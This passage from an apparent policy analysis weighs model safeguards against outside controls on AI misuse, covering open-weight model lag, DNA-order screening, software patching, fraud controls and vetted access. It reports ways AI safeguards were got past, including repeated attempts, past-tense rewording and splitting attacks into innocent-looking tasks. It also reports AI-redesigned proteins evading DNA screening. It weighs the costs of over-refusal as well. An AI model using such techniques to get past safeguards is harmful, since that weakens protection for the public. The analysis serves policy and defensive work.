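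Some recent open-weight models hardly need modification. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an analyst's concern that American companies have commercial reasons to warn about cheap Chinese models. But Irregular's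 result also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

### How far open-weight models lag

The alternatives available to a blocked user depend on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Researchers measure the lag by finding a closed model with a similar score and comparing the dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching closed model

The research institute Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, measured by an index of general ability that combines many tests. AISI's comparison in July covered only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from June matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November, a lag of nearly seven months.

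The newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking is slightly longer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that finding to October 2026 and lists an earlier general estimate of about three months. Tom's Hardware also cites a September estimate from Mozilla.

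| Source of the estimate | Date | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| AISI, internal tests | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | General | Just over 4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

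These figures don't establish a trend, because different groups used different tests. AISI's two figures suggest that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range. The true lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and estimates that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is that models have seen the public questions in training.

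An open-weight model can match a leading model's average score without matching its most dangerous ability. AISI cautions that its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into attacks.

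Fasano and colleagues note that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, arrived five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that both models can build complete attacks without human help. GLM-5.3 may still do this less well. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests, although those tests may not have been equally hard. Irregular also tested how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws planted in open-source code, and found that code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successes it examined. Such tests can therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar code, and Irregular has seen the same problem with closed models.

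A newer comparison found a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that the evaluation company Vals asked models to break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. An attempt cost about $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. At those prices, an attacker could afford at least five attempts with DeepSeek's model for each attempt with OpenAI's, which might make up for some of the difference.

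None of these figures measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

### What a delay is worth

A safeguard on a closed model therefore delays wide access to an ability by roughly the time an open-weight model takes to catch up. Until then, few blocked users have an equal alternative, so e is low. Afterwards, e approaches 1 for anyone who can run the open-weight model, and the closed model's safeguard prevents very little harm.

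Suppose that a closed model makes some attack ten times as likely to succeed, that its safeguard blocks 90% of misusers, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later. Before then, blocked users have no other source. If people attempt the attack at a steady rate, the safeguard prevents 81% of successes in the first six months and none afterwards. Over two years, it prevents

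0.81 × 6/24 ≈ 20%

of them. Improving the safeguard so that it blocks 99% of misusers would raise this to about 22%. Lengthening the lag to nine months would raise it to about 30%. Once a safeguard works fairly well, further improvements to it may therefore prevent less harm than anything that slows the spread of the same ability through less protected models.

This calculation makes safeguards look weaker than they are because it follows a single ability. Developers keep releasing stronger models, so there is always some ability that only closed models have, and safeguards keep attackers several months behind for as long as open models lag. The value of this delay depends on how fast models improve. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get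 equally good tools.

In practice, e probably doesn't jump to 1 as soon as an open-weight model catches up. The hackers and extortionists in Anthropic's reports used Claude even though open-weight models were available. They may have needed the best model, or found a ready-made service more convenient. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic can't see the criminals who chose an open-weight model. Many people who act on impulse will never set up their own model, so a refusal may stop them for much longer than the lag.

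Safeguards may also lengthen the lag. Developers can train a model on another model's answers (distillation), and The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 trails so far in hacking. If a closed model's safeguards remove dangerous answers, the copy can learn less about hacking than about other subjects. This could explain why the lag is longer in hacking than in general ability, but recent jumps by closed models could explain it equally well. Anthropic's account of Zhipu is consistent with the idea, although less protected models were still available to copy.

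Delay doesn't necessarily prevent harm if nobody uses the extra time. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his earlier view of open-weight models after a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October 2026. He describes the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialize. But people who disclose flaws are often defenders, so a wave of disclosures doesn't show how many attacks open-weight models have made possible.

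### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Some safeguards may still work after open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Qi and colleagues needed only six steps to undo Llama-2's refusals. The two tests measured different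 things, but the difference makes sense because an attacker has to collect the missing material and teach it to the filtered model.

The main limit of filtering is that the model can still use and explain dangerous information from outside its training data. A user can paste in a scientific paper, or the model can find one with a search tool. Filtering would also leave much ordinary help in place. The clearest benefit in Hong's trial was in cell culture, a standard procedure that a filter aimed at weapons would be unlikely to remove.

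The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from general science. Legitimate researchers who need the removed material would lose some help too. The method suits biology better than hacking, because finding a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge as repairing one, and a model without that knowledge would be a much worse programming assistant.

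Filtering also can't change models that people have already downloaded. For later models, filtering would delay access beyond the usual lag only if every developer of a leading open-weight model adopted it, because a misuser needs just one capable model that has the knowledge.

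## Controls outside the model and how well they work

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, or delete an answer that a user has saved. After that, people outside the developer's control have to prevent the harm, such as DNA suppliers, software maintainers, banks and the police. Their controls also fail, so an assessment should cover what each one stops, who has tried to defeat it and how it fails, as it would for a model's safeguards.

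### Avoiding, defending and remedying

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort such controls by the stage at which they act. In their account of how AI causes harm, a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Refusal training, classifiers and bans act on the first two stages. They use "adaptation" for measures that act on the last three, and divide these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy.

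In one example, a criminal has a model write phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making it harder to find out who works there. It can defend itself by training staff to recognize such emails and by letting very few people open its most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that anything the criminal does steal is less useful. Punishment counts as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of it deters people.

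The scheme can be written as a product:

expected damage = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Avoidance lowers the first factor, defence lowers the second, and remedy lowers the third. Halving all three would cut the damage by seven eighths, even though no single measure would be very good by itself. This estimate is a little too optimistic, because the people who give up are probably the least capable, so those who carry on will succeed more often than the average attacker did before.

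Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as a way to think up measures and make no claims about how well any particular measure works. They also acknowledge that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, whereas open-weight models have recently matched closed ones in hacking after four to seven months.

### DNA-order screening

Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs the DNA, and laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that these companies can screen orders by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer looks suspicious. They then fill, delay or reject the order. This avoidance measure works the same way whether the customer used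 a closed model, an open-weight model or no model.

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed an open letter asking the United States to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. They had little to lose, since most of the cost would fall on DNA suppliers, but the case for this point of control is strong. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* argues that almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and that a small number of suppliers make the complex sequences.

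#### Orders that suppliers should have refused

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested suppliers of synthetic DNA by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen orders voluntarily. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the researchers also obtained the genetic material for the toxin ricin.

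The suppliers' checks on both customers and sequences failed. The buyer was an invented organization without a laboratory, and the delivery address was an office. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) notes that only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Esvelt's *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* stresses that his laboratory found it easy to buy the fragments even from companies that check their customers' orders.

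DNA screening in its 2023 form failed in 36 of 38 cases, or about 95%. The past-tense rewording succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4o. The two figures count different things, but the 88% isn't a good reason to rely on that screening instead of the model's safeguards.

The weakness was that no supplier could see what the others were shipping, just as a filter that checks only one conversation misses the rest of a mosaic attack. But the DNA is only one part of such a project. In Hong's trial, about one novice in 17 completed the three core laboratory tasks, even though the staff had supplied the materials.

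#### Proteins redesigned by AI

Software that screens orders for synthetic nucleic acids mostly looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI tools for protein design can change a protein's sequence while preserving its function, much as a user can reword a request to a language model while keeping its meaning. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025, which *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarizes. AI-generated versions of certain proteins got past at least one screening program in every case. After the researchers patched the software, it flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences.

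Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers ran their tests entirely on computers and didn't show that the new designs would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped their fixes before the study came out, so anyone who learned of the weakness by reading about it was too late to exploit it at suppliers that had installed the update.

A later study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools in the age of AI-assisted protein design*, tested four patched programs on redesigned sequences cut into fragments. Two of the programs reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and upgrades improved the other two. The researchers concluded that the tools were effective. *Compounding asymmetries*, apparently referring to the same tests, emphasizes that performance varied and that fragments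 are still a significant challenge. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the protection depends on which program a supplier uses.

Other researchers are trying to change what the software looks for. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting what a protein does, whatever it looks like, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed an algorithm that estimates how hard it would be to assemble the pieces in an order into a known toxin. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that the algorithm made no mistakes on the researchers' own test data. It examines each order as a whole, much as account review examines many requests together, but it wouldn't detect pieces bought from different suppliers.

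Screening produces false positives too. *Red-teaming as an imperative* cites a check of BLAST, the leading tool for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to something dangerous. A supplier has to pay someone to investigate these results or accept delays to harmless research.

#### How many suppliers have to screen

IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers need to screen before the risk falls meaningfully. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out goals for 2030 that they had first proposed in the IFP strategy. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

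A simple calculation explains why the secrecy matters. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, then

chance that the order gets through = 1 − c × d

where c is the share of suppliers that screen and d is the share of those that would recognize the order. With 80% screening and 90% of those recognizing it, the chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, the chance is 100%, however good the others are.

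Secrecy isn't enough if a refusal has no consequences. An attacker who could keep picking new suppliers at random would get the order through within four tries about 73% of the time. Suppliers therefore need to refuse suspicious orders and report them to someone who can investigate.

#### The law in late 2026

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary for two decades. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and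 biological threats.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

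NIST will also run its own attacks on screening programs and suppliers, where the government previously relied on suppliers' assurances. This would give DNA screening the kind of outside testing that AISI and FAR.AI already carry out on chatbots. If NIST publishes the results, outsiders can see whether the 2023 failure rate has fallen. If it publishes them supplier by supplier, attackers can also see which suppliers have the weakest screening.

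The main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that a later administration could revise the policy. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other objections from American specialists. Esvelt called the policy a welcome start but worried about dangerous sequences ordered in very short pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time.

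The government's record gives some support to that doubt. The new policy came 15 months after its deadline. Under the previous standard, suppliers were to start identifying sequences by function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance still hadn't appeared.

Congress could extend screening to every customer. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in January, would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations. NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate bills. Even then, a buyer whom American companies refuse could try abroad, since ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests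 that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway if they need it to sell in the American market.

Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for a pandemic. In Bernardi's terms, these are defence and remedy. They would help if screening failed, and also in a natural outbreak, which screening orders cannot prevent.

### Repairing software before attackers reach it

Hackers don't depend on a supplier who could refuse them, so the best control is usually defence, which means finding flaws first, writing repairs (patches) and getting users to install them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical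 severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The scan found 6,202 serious flaws by the model's estimate. Security specialists, most of them independent, checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic calculated from this that the scan had probably found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

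Repairing the flaws went much more slowly. By 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. For flaws of every severity, Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's figures as 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or 6%.

These percentages are low partly because Anthropic had sent many of the reports only recently, and it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It may also have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But Anthropic acknowledges that they also reflect a real problem, because many maintainers are volunteers already overwhelmed by poor AI-generated reports, and some asked it to slow down. Companies that fix their own code move faster. In the first three weeks of another Anthropic product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

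A clearinghouse that pooled flaw reports from several AI companies could remove duplicates and put the most urgent first. It would save maintainers time, but they would still have to write and test each patch.

#### From discovery to installation

Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. This is probably too low, because most of the flaws had no patch yet and weren't counted. Suppose four flaws will take 1, 2, 10 and 20 weeks to patch. After three weeks, only the first two are patched, and their average is 1.5 weeks, but the average for all four will be 8.25 weeks.

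A patch protects only those who install it. By convention, whoever finds a vulnerability waits about 45 days after the patch appears before publishing details, so that users have time to update. If patching took two weeks and everyone updated within those 45 days, users would be safe about two months after discovery, well before open-weight models catch up, which takes four to seven months. But Anthropic says only that users often take a long time to update, and gives no figure.

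A patch can increase the danger for people who update late, because attackers can use it to work out the flaw it fixes, as Lee's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed. Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring more than a password to log in and keeping detailed records of network activity.

A patch prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found the flaw and used it, so the number of patched flaws doesn't measure how many attacks the project prevented. As capable models spread, attackers become more likely to find and use any given flaw, which makes patching it more valuable.

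### Fraud controls and policing

Model safeguards can do little against fraud that reads like ordinary conversation, as it did on the dating apps Anthropic investigated. Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking, although separate classifiers block some of the topics they exclude. But a fraudster eventually has to collect money, which gives banks, payment companies and app stores a chance to intervene.

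A bank can also check a flagged payment more easily than a chatbot developer can check a flagged request. The bank can ask the customer, who is usually the victim and has every reason to tell the truth, while the developer can ask only the suspect. A false alarm at the bank may therefore take only a phone call to resolve. Asking the customer works less well if the fraudster has convinced them that the payment is genuine, as happens in romance scams.

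Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped staff at a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made phone calls while posing as someone else. This shows that AI can help with defence, but it is a single case chosen by the company that makes the model. To judge the control, one would need to know how many frauds the same system missed and how many honest payments it held up.

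Policing works partly by deterrence. Bernardi and colleagues suggest making certain harmful uses of AI a crime and agreeing internationally on how to pursue cyberterrorists. A rational criminal would compare the two sides of a simple inequality:

chance of punishment × severity of punishment > gain from the crime

Models can increase the expected gain from misuse by letting a few people deceive many, as the dating-app studio did. They increase the expected punishment only if their use also leaves evidence, and a group that works from another country or for its own government may expect no punishment at all.

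An arrest has one advantage over a ban, because someone in custody can't open another account or switch to an open-weight model. But the police first need to know who to look for, which depends partly on what developers report to them.

Neither Anthropic nor Bernardi and colleagues estimate how often banks stop AI-assisted fraud or how many crimes the threat of arrest prevents. Ordinary fraud and crime statistics can't easily supply these figures, because investigators often don't know whether the criminal used a model. The case for these controls therefore rests on how they work, with very little data on how effective they are.

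### Vetted access

Vetted access programs try to establish whether a user is a defender or an attacker, which a classifier can't determine. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models to find flaws and test systems without certain safeguards that block other users. But in July 2026 Anthropic blocked most of this work on Fable 5 for everyone, apparently because it didn't consider its existing checks good enough for a more capable model.

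Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic offers them in a separate product, Mythos 5, while OpenAI sells a single model, Astra, and planned to unlock its advanced cybersecurity functions only for a small group at first. Mythos 5 shares an underlying model with Anthropic's public product, Fable 5, so both companies rely on safeguards to block other users from abilities that their public products still have. Vetted access therefore can't replace safeguards, because a successful jailbreak would let people use those abilities without vetting.

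A small group of approved users is easier to check and monitor, but it leaves out most defenders. A volunteer who maintains an obscure piece of open-source software as a hobby is less likely than a large bank to have an arrangement with an AI company. Admitting thousands of such people would spread the benefit much further, but it would also give attackers many more accounts to steal and identities to imitate.

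#### Why it takes both the developer and society

Bernardi and colleagues classify access restrictions as developer-side measures because they determine how a capability spreads. But a developer can't carry them out alone. It can decide which functions to unlock and monitor how people use them, but other institutions have to establish who a user is, whether they really work in security and whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. Anthropic, for example, couldn't check its users' nationality in real time when the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5.

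Checks on customers' identities can fail. In the MIT test, most of the DNA suppliers shipped to an organization that didn't exist. Even a perfect check at sign-up wouldn't be enough, because criminals have used stolen API keys to run Claude through honest customers' accounts. A developer can look for unusual activity on those accounts, but the customer has to protect the key, and the police have to pursue the thief.

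Society also has to use the time gained by restricting access. Anthropic argues that Glasswing gives important defenders an advantage before models like Mythos become widely available, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for the same reason. At 75 patches a month, maintainers would need 52 months to fix the 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected from its open-source scan. They will probably speed up as the 90-day deadlines approach, but they would have to work about eight times as fast to finish within six to seven months, which is how far GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models.

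### Coverage, failures, speed and cost

The table lists what the works discussed above measured or specified. An empty cell means that they give no figure for AI-assisted misuse, though banks and police forces may have their own figures.

| Control | Coverage | Known failure rate | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | US researchers with federal life-science funding, fully from October 2027 | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised orders in 2023; patched software missed 3% of AI-redesigned sequences in 2025 | Acts before the DNA ships | |
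| Software repair through Glasswing | Flaws reported in 281 open-source projects by May 2026 | 455 of 530 serious reported flaws unpatched on 22 May 2026 | About two weeks to a patch, probably an underestimate | |
| Fraud controls | | | | |
| Policing | | | | |
| Vetted access | About 50 Glasswing partners in May 2026 | | | |

The failure rates can't be ranked. A flaw that had no patch in May may have had one by June, but a supplier can't take back DNA it has shipped. The 36 suppliers failed against people trying to deceive them, while the 3% comes from a computer test of repaired software.

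The cost column is empty, which makes it hard to decide where to spend additional money. Anthropic has published what its newest classifiers cost to run and how long attackers spent trying to get past them. A government choosing between better classifiers and more DNA screening would need the equivalent figures for screening, including what suppliers spend investigating false alarms. NIST's planned tests could provide the failure rates, but the cost figures would have to come from suppliers.

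## The arguments over who should carry the main weight

Without those cost figures, the dispute over who should be mainly responsible for preventing misuse rests largely on arguments about who can recognise it, who can act in time and what happens if they fail.

### Society first

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the society-first view in their 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. In outline, they argue:

1. Whether an answer does harm usually depends on what the user does with it.
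2. The model doesn't know what the user will do.
3. A model strict enough to refuse everything a criminal could use would refuse a great deal of legitimate work, and a more lenient one would help criminals.
4. Attackers have to use the answer somewhere, and defenders there can see things the model can't.
5. The main defences against misuse therefore belong there.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email, which looks like any other email to the model. The recipient's email provider, however, can check the link against a list of malicious websites. The two consider email scanners and such lists the best defence, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Propaganda raises the same difficulty, because a model that refused to write anything false would still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in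 which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the argument to a whole attack. In its example, a criminal has a model look for targets on social media, write to them and exploit accounts with the passwords it collects. The essay argues that none of these tasks is malicious in itself, and that only the attacker's own software contains the plan. That goes slightly too far, since getting into accounts with harvested passwords is hard to mistake for legitimate work such as marketing. But the argument fits the GTG-1002 campaign well, because those hackers split their attacks into tasks that looked legitimate.

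Even a perfect defence against jailbreaks wouldn't rebut this argument, so falling attack success rates don't either. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that developers might be able to fix jailbreaks, but said their concern was misuse that doesn't require a jailbreak.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving the model the missing context. They argue that a model would need extensive access to personal information to judge a user's intentions, which would break a basic rule of computer security that no program should have more access than its task requires. It would also create a new store of private data for attackers to steal. They accept account review, which is a better way to get some context, and would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The defences they want outside the model can therefore still be inside the company, and their version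 of society first gives developers a good deal to do.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe objects that the conclusion is too general. He thinks finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding one level or another don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of fake intimate images supports him. They first listed these images as an exception because they thought the content was harmful in itself, but later corrected this because a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

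The third premise is therefore really about price. Refusing a whole class of requests is worthwhile if

m × h > (1 − m) × c

where m is the share of those requests that are malicious, h is the harm that refusing a malicious one prevents, and c is the cost of refusing a harmless one. Suppose that refusing a phishing email prevents $10 of losses and refusing an ordinary email costs its writer 10 cents. Refusing emails would then pay only if more than about 1 in 100 were malicious. If refusing a malicious question about enhancing viruses prevents $10 million of expected harm, and refusing a scientist's question costs $100, refusal pays when more than about 1 in 100,000 are malicious. The model lacks context in both cases, but it can afford to refuse in ignorance in the second. (The harm prevented falls towards zero if the user can easily get the same help elsewhere, so the $10 million could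 be far too high.)

### Using the time before a capability spreads

A different argument for putting society first starts from how quickly AI capabilities spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI out of malicious hands by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and adding technical safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she does not think society can keep the means from those people indefinitely.

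Toner's reason is that the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls rapidly once somebody has reached it. A task that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had needed less and less uranium over time. Inspectors would start by monitoring large stockpiles and end up monitoring anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

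She proposes using the delay, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare:

preparation time = date when the capability becomes widely available − date when people can clearly see it coming

For hacking, society could use this time to build the best models into widely used defensive software, plan for recovery from major attacks and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for key materials, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease surveillance and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

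The plan works if the preparations take less time than the buffer provides, but the record so far is not encouraging. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones in hacking, and volunteers were still far behind in repairing the flaws that Anthropic's scan had found. In biology, Toner, replying to a paper from March 2025, thought the buffer period had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. The new American rules on buying synthetic DNA take full effect in October 2027, about two and a half years after that paper.

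Toner thinks the buffer may sometimes be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive at once. She argues that preparation is a better bet than restricting access, but doesn't claim it will definitely prevent catastrophe.

She also wants to lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts would make it start earlier, and she praises AI companies for running uplift trials. Limited delays in releasing the strongest capabilities would make it end later. Such delays depend partly on safeguards, because if a company sells a dangerous model to the public and anyone can get past its safeguards, the buffer ends on the day of release. Safeguards therefore complement efforts to prepare society during this period, because they help provide the time for them.

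In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that companies would give society much warning, because a developer has little reason to find out how much its model could help a hacker. If it learns that the model could help a lot and it can't prevent this, it has to admit to selling the model anyway. They wanted outsiders to do the testing and use it as an early warning. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since advertised the hacking abilities of Mythos and Astra, perhaps because restricted access lets them sell a dangerous model to only some customers.

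#### Whether governments would use the time

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had sharpened their case against controlling access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare such control with resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so a government that wanted lasting control would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and keep adding powers as techniques spread. If a breakthrough then made training much cheaper, a society that had relied on control and neglected its other defences would suffer worse damage.

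They also think governments have overreacted to new technology before. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It eventually lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This case shows that a government can misjudge a technology, but encryption protects people directly in a way that most AI capabilities don't.

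Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people other than the wrongdoers and bypasses the normal process of government. The suspension of Fable 5 a month later scores highly on all three. No one had identified an attack that used the jailbreak, the order restricted Anthropic and its customers, and officials issued it within about a day of receiving Amazon's findings.

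Kapoor and Narayanan themselves raise the obvious objection to resilience, that governments have known about it for years and done little. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they concede that the US federal government isn't known for competence at these things. By contrast, a president can act alone to restrict an AI company, and doing so feels fair because it burdens the company that created the risk.

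Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with later technologies. That may be right over ten years, but it is a weak answer for the next six months. If officials can't organise the better defence before a capability spreads, they may still have to rely on the worse one for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

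### Developers first

Some people argue that developers should provide the main barrier to misuse because the dangerous help would come from their models. They point out that a company hosting a model sees a harmful request before anyone else knows that a crime is planned. When the company improves a classifier, the change reaches every user at once, whereas better security practices have to reach schools, hospitals and small firms one at a time. They also argue that prevention matters because some of the worst harms, such as an engineered epidemic, cannot be reversed.

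FAR.AI adds that blocked attackers can go to another model, so every leading developer needs safeguards. Timm and colleagues ask only that each company meet their minimal standard, which it can do with defences that competitors have already published. They don't conclude that every model must be impossible to misuse, and they consider the right overall level of security a complex question. Since the cost of breaking the models they tested varied more than a hundredfold, the easiest improvements may be at the companies with the weakest safeguards.

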